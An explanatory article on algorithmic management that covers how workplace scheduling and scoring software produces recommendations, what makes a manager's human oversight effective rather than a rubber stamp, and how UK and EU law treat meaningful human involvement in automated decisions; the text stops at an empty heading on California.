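# Human override in algorithmic management: designing scheduling and evaluation software that leaves decisions with managers

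## How scheduling and evaluation software shapes a manager's decision

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's work of instructing, scheduling, monitoring and evaluating workers. Digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, were the first to use it widely, and a worker on a platform may deal only with the app. Shops, warehouses, banks and call centres now use it too, usually with a manager between the software and the worker. According to the European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), algorithmic management is frequently part of older software that a firm already runs. It need not involve artificial intelligence (AI). Software that simply lists everyone who clocked in late three times in a month would qualify.

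Firms outside the platforms mostly use such systems to support their staff's decisions, according to *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, a study of Amazon warehouses (Cheon and Erickson, 2025). The software gives the manager a recommendation in the form of a schedule, a score, a ranking or a flag. What the manager can do with it depends heavily on choices that other people made earlier. Two invented cases help show where those choices are made.

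A shop manager opens her scheduling program and sees that next week's roster has fewer people on Saturday afternoon than she would have chosen. She knows that the town is holding a street market that day. A warehouse supervisor sees a list that includes a worker whose score for the past week is below the level the company expects, and the software proposes a written warning. The supervisor remembers that this worker spent part of the week training a new colleague. Both managers have local knowledge, meaning relevant facts that the software lacks.

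### From sales records to a roster

A scheduling system starts by forecasting demand. *Concept*, a page in the administrator guide from the business-software company Workday, describes how one current product does this. The program first takes in past records and cleans them by removing duplicates, writing a zero wherever an interval has no data, replacing outliers, and adding events such as holidays and promotions. The vendor designed these steps, and they can introduce errors. If a shop's till was offline one afternoon, the record may show an afternoon without customers. If last year's market brought a crowd, the program may have treated the high figure as an outlier and replaced it with one for a normal Saturday. The shop manager can still address such errors if her employer lets her add local events or correct the records. Early correction helps because every later step builds on the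 forecast.

The program then trains a model on daily figures from all the units the customer schedules, and produces a daily forecast for each unit. Workday uses either a trend-based model, which extends past patterns forward, or gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model is chosen when the customer first sets up the product, and a shop manager is unlikely to have a say in it.

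Next, the program splits the day's total into intervals of an hour, half an hour or fifteen minutes, based on the unit's historical pattern. The afternoon forecast can therefore be wrong even when the daily total is right. If the market draws people after two o'clock, the program will still distribute Saturday's customers according to the pattern of earlier Saturdays. A manager who looks only at the daily total won't notice the error.

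Customers then have to become staff. Workday calls the rules for this "labor mapping rules", and in their simplest general form they amount to a division:

staff required = forecast demand ÷ demand that one person can handle, rounded up, and never less than a set minimum

The employer chooses the divisor and the minimum, usually at head office. A divisor that suits a large store with self-checkouts will leave a small shop short-staffed if the person at the till also unpacks deliveries. The shop manager can rarely change the divisor. She can tell head office that it is wrong for her shop, which may improve later rosters but won't fix the current one.

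Finally, a program called an optimiser searches possible combinations of people and shifts for the roster that best meets the staffing requirement within several limits. Law and collective agreements set rest periods and maximum hours, workers state when they are available, and the employer sets a labour budget, which caps hours or wages. If the forecast calls for more hours than the budget allows, the optimiser will leave some intervals short-staffed. The budget is then a binding constraint, meaning a rule or limit that changed the result the software would otherwise have given.

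A roster may have too few staff on Saturday afternoon because the program forecasts few customers or because the budgeted hours ran out. The finished roster may look the same in either case, but the shop manager needs to know which it is. If the forecast is too low, she can correct it using her knowledge of the market. If the budget is the cause, the program may already forecast a busy afternoon, and she has to take hours from a quieter day or ask someone above her for more. She can usually still move shifts before the roster goes out, but if she doesn't know the cause, she may solve the wrong problem.

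### From scans to a warning

An evaluation system runs through a similar chain, but its input is one person's conduct. Cheon and Erickson describe such a chain in unusual detail. They interviewed 16 workers from Amazon warehouses in twelve US states and followed three online communities where such workers discuss the job. None of the 16 was a manager, and the researchers had no access to the warehouses, so the details below are workers' accounts of how the system works.

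The software first collects data from scans. A worker scans a badge to log in, then scans items, shelves and containers all day. The system uses the times of these scans to calculate a rate, the number of tasks completed per hour. The employer decided which actions produce a scan, and much work produces none, including restocking stations, clearing away empty containers and teaching. One worker who trained others explained that the computer shows her doing nothing unless she enters a labour code by hand. In some warehouses managers enter these codes themselves. The supervisor in the invented case could step in most easily at this stage. If he had recorded the training hours on the day, the low score might never have appeared. A week later, he has to dispute a score that is already in the system.

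The system then turns its measures into a score. Where it uses several measures, a common method is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × measure 1) + (weight 2 × measure 2) + …

The measures might be speed, errors and attendance, and the employer or the vendor picks the weights. Each weight reflects a judgement about what the job consists of, and anything the formula leaves out effectively has a weight of zero. In the Amazon accounts, one measure, the rate, largely determines the evaluation. An interviewee complained that workers get no credit for large items that are hard to process, and that a fifteen-minute break counts against their rate, so they have to work faster afterwards. A supervisor normally can't change the weights but can know what the formula leaves out.

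The employer also sets the threshold, the score below which the system flags someone, and this threshold changes. Workers in the online communities described a standard of over 200 items an hour for newly hired pickers (people who fetch goods from the shelves) and 420 in peak season. One interviewee recalled that 99.6% of the expected rate still counted as underperformance if the manager saw no excuse for it. A small difference in output can therefore determine whether a worker appears on the supervisor's list. The warehouses also limit idle time. By one account, the system logs "time off task" after three to five minutes without activity, and more than two hours of it means immediate dismissal.

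The last step is the proposed action, which follows from the employer's disciplinary or bonus policy. Managers have the most discretion at this step. In Cheon and Erickson's interviews, managers ask the worker what happened during the gap and then either clear the record or give a verbal warning, which they can escalate. Workers often have an explanation, because scanners log people out without notice and a stopped conveyor causes the workers beside it to miss their targets.

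A manager's intervention doesn't always make the record more accurate. Some interviewees said that it helps to be on good terms with the manager when an error needs correcting. Another said that managers edit the activity records to hide hours that would make their own throughput figures look poor. The sixteen interviewees were recruited through online forums, so their accounts can't show how common this is. But they do show that managers who can correct records can also falsify them, and employers who let managers edit records have to account for both.

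### Accepting, changing or ignoring the recommendation

A manager who receives a recommended roster or warning can accept it, override it, or do nothing, in which case the default applies. An override is a manager's change to, or rejection of, a recommendation, whether she moves one shift or discards the whole roster.

The default is what happens if the manager does nothing, and two employers with identical software can set it in opposite ways. One shop's roster may go to staff automatically at noon on Friday, while another's stays a draft until the manager publishes it. The warehouse warning may go out after three days without a response, or it may lapse. The employer or vendor chooses the default when setting up the system, which determines whether the manager has to act to issue a decision or to stop it. If warnings go out automatically, a busy supervisor can discipline a worker without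 ever opening the list.

A manager who does open the list faces a different difficulty, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The warehouse supervisor shows automation bias if he remembers the training hours but still approves the warning because the score seems more precise than his memory. If nobody told him about the training, he lacks information, and advising him to trust the machine less would not help. Accepting a recommendation after checking that it is right is not automation bias either. All three cases look the same from the outside, because in each the supervisor approves and the warning goes out.

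### What managers report

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, has asked managers directly about such software. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. They answered questions about 15 kinds of tool. Four instruct workers (allocating schedules is one of these), seven monitor them, for example by recording work speed or location, and four evaluate them by setting targets, rewarding good work, sanctioning poor work or keeping a leaderboard. A firm with a single tool counts as an adopter. A later summary, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives these shares of managers whose firms provide the tools:

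| | Any tool | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Firms also differ in how many tools they have. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76% of US managers say their firms provide ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often provide between three and five. The gap is widest for the more intrusive tools. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), from the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), highlights monitoring of workers' conversations and communications, at 55% of US firms against 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan. Tools that sanction poor performance are less common than tools that reward good performance (14% against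 23% across all six countries), so the shop manager's situation is probably much more common than the warehouse supervisor's.

The adoption figures are high partly because the definition is broad, as the OECD says in a note. It includes software that collects data about workers without processing it, so a firm that merely records working time electronically is an adopter. The survey also counts a firm that uses one tool in one department the same as a firm that uses such tools throughout. Surveys that ask workers about specific uses give much lower figures. In *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, 19% of EU employees say that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that it allocates their tasks and only 10% that it determines their working hours. Surveys of firms also vary widely. A study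 by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) cites a 2024 survey that puts use at 14.5% of firms, and advises caution because the surveys differ in their wording and in whom they ask. The OECD's 79% is best read as the share of managers whose firms have at least some software of this kind, rather than the share of workers who have a program setting their hours or scoring their work.

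On the effects, 60% of the managers say that the tools improve the quality of their decisions. They put this down to more information, more speed and, perhaps surprisingly, more autonomy. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who use the tools report at least one concern. Unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong comes first, at 28%. Another 27% report that they cannot follow the logic of a decision or recommendation, and the same share see inadequate protection of workers' health. (The groups may overlap.)

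These are all perceptions. The OECD did not check whether rosters fitted demand better or whether fewer undeserved warnings went out, and a manager with a strong automation bias would presumably also report that the software had improved her decisions. Managers also disagree about how the tools affect bias against workers. Those in the United States commonly believe that the tools reduce it, while those in Europe and Japan more often see no effect or an increase. The 60% is therefore weak evidence that decisions have improved, though it is decent evidence that many managers welcome the help. The complaints are perceptions too, but the one about logic describes a practical obstacle. A shop manager who cannot follow how the program arrived at Saturday's staffing cannot tell a low forecast from an exhausted budget, so she cannot know whether the forecast accounts for the street market.

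## What separates a real decision from a sign-off

If the warehouse supervisor clears his whole list of warnings without reading it, each approval is a sign-off, meaning he gave it without really considering whether the recommendation was right. Employers who have a manager review the software's recommendations usually promise what researchers call effective or meaningful oversight, which is review by a person who has the information, authority, time and motive to change the result, and who uses them. Either can end in the same click on "approve", so evidence of which took place has to come from the supervisor's situation.

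### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do that reliably only if she meets four conditions. She must know that something is about to go wrong and what would prevent it (epistemic access), have an action available that would prevent it (causal power), be able to choose that action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). Their examples come from hiring, university admissions and factory robots, but the conditions fit the warehouse well.

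The supervisor needs to understand both the system and the case. He needs to know that the score counts scans, that teaching produces none, and that this worker spent part of the week teaching. He doesn't need to know the exact weights in the formula, as long as he knows enough to recognise an undeserved warning. If nobody told him about the training, he could study the screen for ten minutes and still only confirm that the score is below the threshold, which the software had already shown.

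A supervisor's lack of power is most deceptive when he has what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which only seem to make a difference. Their examples include stop buttons that don't work and workplaces that ignore the person's actions by default. In the warehouse, the screen might have a "reject" button while the personnel department reissues every rejected warning the next morning. An unattractive option is still real. If the supervisor has to write a page of explanation to reject a warning, he still has the power to reject it, though he may start to avoid doing so.

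Self-control includes attention, which a supervisor can lose through no fault of their own. Sterz and colleagues describe a job watching over self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The supervisor may be in a similar state by the fortieth warning of a night shift. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, yet they found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. A redesigned screen that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, but they still doubted whether it had any effect. The study was small and examined the tutors' experience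 of the work rather than how many errors they caught, but it suggests that boredom can set in at a workload far below a busy supervisor's.

The supervisor could meet all three of these conditions and still not care whether the warning is fair. Perhaps his bonus depends on his team's average rate, and a warning might push a slow worker to leave. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring and also invite only the best candidates. Her two duties conflict if making the process fairer means inviting people who look less suitable. Poor intentions can lead to a bad override as easily as a bad approval. By one Amazon worker's account, managers with plenty of knowledge and power edited activity records to protect their own throughput figures.

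Sterz and colleagues argue that knowledge, power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so they sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A supervisor who lacked any of the first three would therefore be hard to blame for an undeserved warning. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough, since a slightly awkward roster requires less care than a dismissal. They derived these four conditions by analysing the concept, and they say that much of the link to practical factors still needs empirical research. An employer can use the conditions to find out what is missing from a supervisor's job, but meeting them on paper would not show that the supervisor catches errors.

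### Required approval and the power to correct

An employer also has to decide where in the process to put the supervisor. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two positions by asking what happens without the person. If the process cannot produce a result until she contributes, she is "in the loop", and they compare her to a gate. If the process produces a result by default but she can stop or change it, she is "on the loop", and they compare her to a switch. (Baum also co-wrote the paper on the four conditions, so it is no surprise that the two fit together.)

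A warehouse supervisor's role depends on what happens to a proposed warning if he does nothing. He is a gate if the warning lapses without his approval, and a switch if it goes out after three days unless he objects. An established scale of automation lists these two arrangements as neighbouring levels, as though the computer merely had a little more authority in the second. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between them. A required approval is still a gate even if the person gives it without thinking.

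Suppose a supervisor who can only object to warnings examines one, finds it fair and lets it go out. The warning would have gone out even if he hadn't looked at it. Baum and Laux argue that he still did something of value, because he vouched for the warning and would have stopped it if it had been wrong. They think much of effective oversight consists of checking decisions and letting them stand. But unless someone records that he checked, his review looks the same as no review.

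Correction can also happen at other times. A personnel officer might review last month's warnings and find that trainers keep getting them. Or she might bar the system in advance from proposing a warning for any week with logged training hours, and revise that limit as she sees how it works. Both can prevent many future errors, but only an objection made while a warning is pending can stop that warning from taking effect.

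Baum and Laux also claim that oversight, strictly speaking, is always corrective. On their account, a person who must click "approve" on every case is part of the process, and approving cases doesn't by itself make her its overseer. This is partly a matter of definition. A supervisor who must approve every warning and investigates each one carefully protects his workers well, whether or not he is called an overseer, and Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles. But they worry that he then checks a process he also has to keep running, which invites conflicts of interest and automation bias. They propose that someone further from the process review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the system flag where the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. They do not expect either measure to remove the problem entirely.

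They also ask whether a person forms her judgement separately from the machine or through it. In one of their examples, a clinician has used an intensive-care warning system for so long that she now recognises danger largely in the system's terms, even when she overrides it. Something similar could happen to a supervisor who knows his team mainly from a dashboard. He may sincerely agree that a worker is slow, but if his idea of a slow worker comes from the score, his agreement adds little.

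### Seeing every case or examining a few

Required approval guarantees that someone is present for every case, but it can easily become routine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the strongest and slowest form of control, one that "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Giving a person the power to correct decisions instead leaves them free to concentrate, but no one will look at most cases.

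Suppose the software proposes 60 warnings a week, six of them undeserved. A proper check takes ten minutes, including a talk with the worker, and always catches an undeserved warning. Checking all 60 would take ten hours, and the supervisor has two. If he must approve each warning, he can spend only two minutes on each, which is too short for the talk. If warnings go out unless he objects, he can check 12 properly, but the other 48 will go out unchecked. If he picks the 12 at random, he will find an average of 1.2 of the six undeserved warnings.

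Neither arrangement works well at that volume. The employer could give him more time, or lower the threshold so that the software proposes fewer warnings. It could also tell him which workers trained colleagues or had a scanner fail that week, so that he can start with them and probably find far more than 1.2 errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining the arrangements according to what is at stake, reserving individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. On that principle, a warning that could lead to dismissal should wait for the supervisor's approval, while a reminder about badge scans could go out unless he objects.

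### Would a different judgement have changed the outcome?

A simple test of whether a manager decided anything is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if she had judged the case differently. Suppose the warehouse supervisor had concluded that the warning was undeserved. If it would then have been dropped, the outcome depended on his judgement. If the personnel department would have reissued it, or if the payroll program had already cut the worker's bonus based on the raw score, the decision was made elsewhere.

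The test is good at exposing pseudo-options, but a supervisor who approves everything unread will also pass it. If he had judged a warning unfair, he would have rejected it and the rejection would have held, but he never judged it. We therefore need a second test that changes the facts of the case instead of the supervisor's opinion. For example, if the worker's low score had come from a broken scanner rather than slow work, would he have noticed and decided differently? A real decision requires both that the outcome depends on the manager's judgement and that this judgement depends on the case.

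Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used information theory to measure how far a human rather than a machine causes a result. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) defines the measure as the expected share of the person's unique contribution to the outcome. Roughly, a person contributes nothing of her own if the software's output alone is enough to predict every result. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both people's measured contribution and how responsible they felt in two laboratory experiments with a classification task (Douer and Meyer, 2019, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*).

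A large share does not prove good judgement, however. A supervisor who decided each warning by tossing a coin would also have a large share, because the results would be very hard to predict from the score. Perhaps for this reason, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds a separate measure of how reasonable a person's action was in a single past event.

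The most obvious statistic, the override rate, is the share of recommendations that managers change or reject, but it doesn't show how carefully they reviewed them. Suppose software proposes 100 warnings, of which 95 are deserved. A careful supervisor who finds all five errors will approve 95. A colleague who rejects every twentieth warning without reading any of them will also approve 95, and will most likely miss all five errors. If the software had made no errors, the careful supervisor would have approved all 100, so good oversight of a good tool should produce frequent agreement. Ben Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that some official guidance, including that of the UK's data protection regulator, treats too much agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Such agreement is a reasonable cause for suspicion,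 but if an employer set a quota of overrides, managers would reject recommendations to meet it rather than judge each case.

A right to refuse the software's output doesn't prove that a person is really making the decision, either. Vendors and courts often point to this right, and Green quotes the developer of a tool that scores criminal defendants, who said judges "are not required to follow" the result. But he also describes London police officers who believed a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Officers in both cities were free to reject the matches, but this didn't lead them to examine the matches properly.

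The opposite test is whether the outcome would have been different without the software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected to the use of a risk score in his sentencing, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Similarly, if a forecast persuades a shop manager to add someone on Tuesday, the roster is still her decision as long as she could have concluded that the forecast was wrong.

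### When oversight protects a flawed tool

Green's main argument is that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen require human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do what is expected of them. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't do it reliably, since they follow bad advice, reject good advice and often make results worse when they intervene.

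If that is right, oversight requirements also do harm by reassuring people that a flawed tool is safe to use, which reduces the pressure to fix or abandon it. The organisation can praise the tool for outperforming humans and still answer criticism by pointing to the human who checks it. In Green's example, the Austrian employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as merely a "second opinion" when the public objected. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person who approved the decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research in which putting a human in the loop increased the uptake of AI but possibly made decisions less accurate.

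Green writes about governments, but he says much of his analysis applies elsewhere, and he addresses companies directly in an op-ed quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). His argument applies to the warehouse too. If the score is regularly lower for people because they train colleagues, the employer should record training hours properly or stop using the score for warnings. Relying on supervisors to catch the same error every week doesn't fix the score, and some workers will have a supervisor who misses it.

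He would keep people involved, but before using a tool, the institution would have to show that it is reliable and suits the kind of decision in question. Where a decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, he would rely mainly on the software. Where it needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless tests showed that the tool helped them. A disciplinary warning depends heavily on the worker's explanation, so under this scheme a supervisor would decide without the score until the employer had evidence that seeing it led to better decisions.

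The institution would also have to show that the proposed oversight works. Green suggests experiments with ordinary people, then with the professionals who will use the tool, followed by continued monitoring. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the published justification. A private firm has no electorate, but a works council or union could perhaps play a similar role.

Sterz and colleagues urge critics not to dismiss oversight before it is clear what effective oversight is. They describe the research as mixed and mention studies in which operators caught a machine's errors. Green himself acknowledges one such case, a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose erroneous scores staff were often able to override. The best reply to him builds on such cases by arguing that many failures of oversight may happen because people lack the knowledge, power,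 attention or motive they need, and that the remedy is then to supply what is missing.

Green anticipates part of this reply. He doubts that training and better design can fully solve the problem, because an overseer has to check a system that predicts better than she does, which is harder than making the prediction herself. This is a serious difficulty for a judge with a risk score, but less so for a manager with local knowledge. The shop manager only has to know about the street market, not forecast better than the program in general. Green is right that a missing fact belongs in the system if it recurs, as training hours do. But no employer can list in advance everything that might matter in a particular week, and a person who can change the result is hard to replace when an unlisted fact matters.

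The reply doesn't address another of his objections, that even perfect oversight would only correct a tool's mistakes and could make an unjust tool harder to oppose. If an employer shouldn't discipline people over a few minutes of idle time at all, having a supervisor check that the minutes are counted correctly doesn't help much.

The two sides are closer on the need for evidence than they first appear. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements without real reviewing power "fictional human oversight" and asks organisations to test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. Those tests would cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary and part of what Green wants an institution to prove. They may be difficult to carry out, because *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that compliance criteria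 are hard to make measurable and that standard evaluation methods may miss much of what happens between people, software and the organisation around them. Green would still place the burden of proof on the institution that wants to use the tool. That seems right for disciplinary warnings, since the employer chose the score and the threshold and can test both, while a worker sees only the warning.

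## What the law counts as human involvement

An employer may have to prove that its supervisor actually reviews the warnings he approves. In the UK, the EU and California, special rules apply to important decisions that software makes alone, and an employer can avoid those rules by showing that a person took part. Other laws require a person to take part in certain decisions. Under either kind of law, a court or regulator may have to decide whether clicking "approve" was enough. The tests differ in which decisions they cover and in what the supervisor must know, do and be able to change. Most of them don't cover the shop manager's roster.

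### A review for every decision

On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

The new articles cover a "significant decision", meaning one that has a legal effect on a person or affects them to a similar degree. Such a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what makes involvement meaningful. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person should:

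- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the result;
- be able to influence the result;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

This list covers most of the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but omits motive. A supervisor whose bonus depends on his team's average rate could satisfy all five criteria.

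The ICO expects the person to apply the criteria to every decision, and it rejects occasional spot checks because they would leave some decisions unchecked. In the earlier example of 60 warnings, the 48 that the supervisor let go out unchecked would be solely automated decisions if they significantly affect the workers, however carefully he checked the other 12.

The person must take part in the decision before the employer applies it, so designing the system or entering data doesn't count. A supervisor who logs training hours improves the score but has not taken part in the decision to warn anyone. The ICO also wants employers to record how the person was involved, which would help a supervisor prove that he checked the warnings he let stand.

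Two of the ICO's examples come from workplaces. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a personnel manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. In the other, a system predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets his pay for each shift without anyone reviewing the result, which makes it a solely automated decision with a significant effect.

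The ICO says that software does not make a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An employer who sent lateness warnings automatically could therefore argue that a person made the decision when setting the rule. This argument would be much weaker for the warehouse score, because its formula evaluates the worker by weighing speed, errors and attendance.

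The ICO has also looked at what employers do, although in hiring rather than discipline. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the legal publisher Chambers. Most of them thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the resulting report, describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

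The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions even though she clicked the button. She made real human decisions about the green candidates on the same screen. The ICO contrasts her with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides. In the warehouse, some warnings could likewise be solely automated if the supervisor investigated those for workers he values and approved the rest unread.

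Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, and the ICO doesn't say how many fell short. It cites a survey of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The case of the red candidates is more useful as a guide to the law, because it shows that the regulator doesn't count access to the evidence, training and a working "reject" button as enough human involvement if the manager doesn't use them.

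The ICO lets UK employers choose between real human involvement in each decision and full automation with safeguards, so an employer whose supervisor only signs off has not necessarily broken the law. The safeguards include telling the person about the decision and letting them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, so they could apply to a score that counts sick days. The legal problem arises when an employer treats a sign-off as a human decision and therefore leaves out the safeguards.

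The wording of Article 22A is already law, but the five criteria may still change. Consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported in August that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, lists "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the next steps, which suggests, though only indirectly, that the guidance was not final by then. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027 at the earliest.

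### When the score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), from which the UK law descends, still starts from a prohibition. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The article doesn't define "solely", but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

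The Court of Justice of the EU widened the meaning of "decision" in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the applicant would have had trouble getting an explanation from anyone, because the agency would fall outside the rule on automated decisions and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

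A worker could try the same argument against a warehouse score, especially if an outside vendor calculates it. But SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations. When one employer both produces the score and issues the warning, there is no gap between organisations to close, and a court might ask only whether the supervisor considered the case. The ruling still weakens the defence that software only recommends. If supervisors nearly always follow the score, an employer can't safely assume that the decision is the supervisor's click rather than the score.

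In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A trade secret doesn't automatically defeat such a request, because the firm can submit the secret to a court or regulator, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's. For the warehouse worker, a useful explanation might be that she would have met the threshold if someone had logged her training hours.

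Amsterdam's court of appeal examined a human review more closely in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber maintained that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted that review in 2021. The appeal court found the human involvement to be little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualified the reviewers to judge the cases, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. Under the appeal ruling, an employer has to prove more than the existence of a review team, which is difficult if it has kept poor records.

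The Dutch data protection authority went on to fine Uber €825 million on 17 August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of Article 13, which requires a company to tell people how it uses their data. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the case concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers they linked to fraud, for example because of unnecessary detours. The authority also found that software had permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings.

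Uber denies that it automated permanent removals, says that the suspensions were usually brief, and plans to appeal. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But the authority treated the loss of income during a suspension as serious enough for Article 22, which matters to employers who suspend people before investigating. Hiring will probably face more scrutiny too, because data protection authorities across the EU have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for joint enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

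### Laws that require a person with authority

Under data protection law, the question is whether a person took part in a decision that has already been made. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates the system and the job of overseeing it. The act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that monitor and evaluate workers, influence promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. It covers only AI, so it would not normally apply to software that lists late arrivals under a fixed rule.

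Article 14 requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system.

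These duties make a good decision possible but don't require the supervisor to investigate each warning. An employer could buy a well-designed system, train the supervisor, and still give him two minutes per case. It would be debatable whether that was effective oversight, although the GDPR might still apply to the individual decisions. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems of this kind.

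The Platform Work Directive is more demanding, but it applies only to digital labour platforms. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and must involve workers' representatives in evaluating the effects of automated decisions at least every two years. The people overseeing the systems need the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

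That protection is unusual because none of the other laws discussed here deals so directly with an overseer who knows that a decision is wrong but fears the consequences of changing it. It can't make the overseer care about the worker, but it removes one reason to let a wrong decision stand. Article 11 adds a right to an explanation and to a human review of important decisions, with a written reply within two weeks.

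The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, so a platform worker's exact protection will depend on where they live. Those laws were due by 2 December 2026, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reported that countries were still preparing them in August.

In its 2025 resolution on algorithmic management, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose similar rules for workplaces in general. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose such a law. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting unions and employers' organisations on a Quality Jobs Act that could cover algorithmic management.

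### California's move from investigation to corroboration

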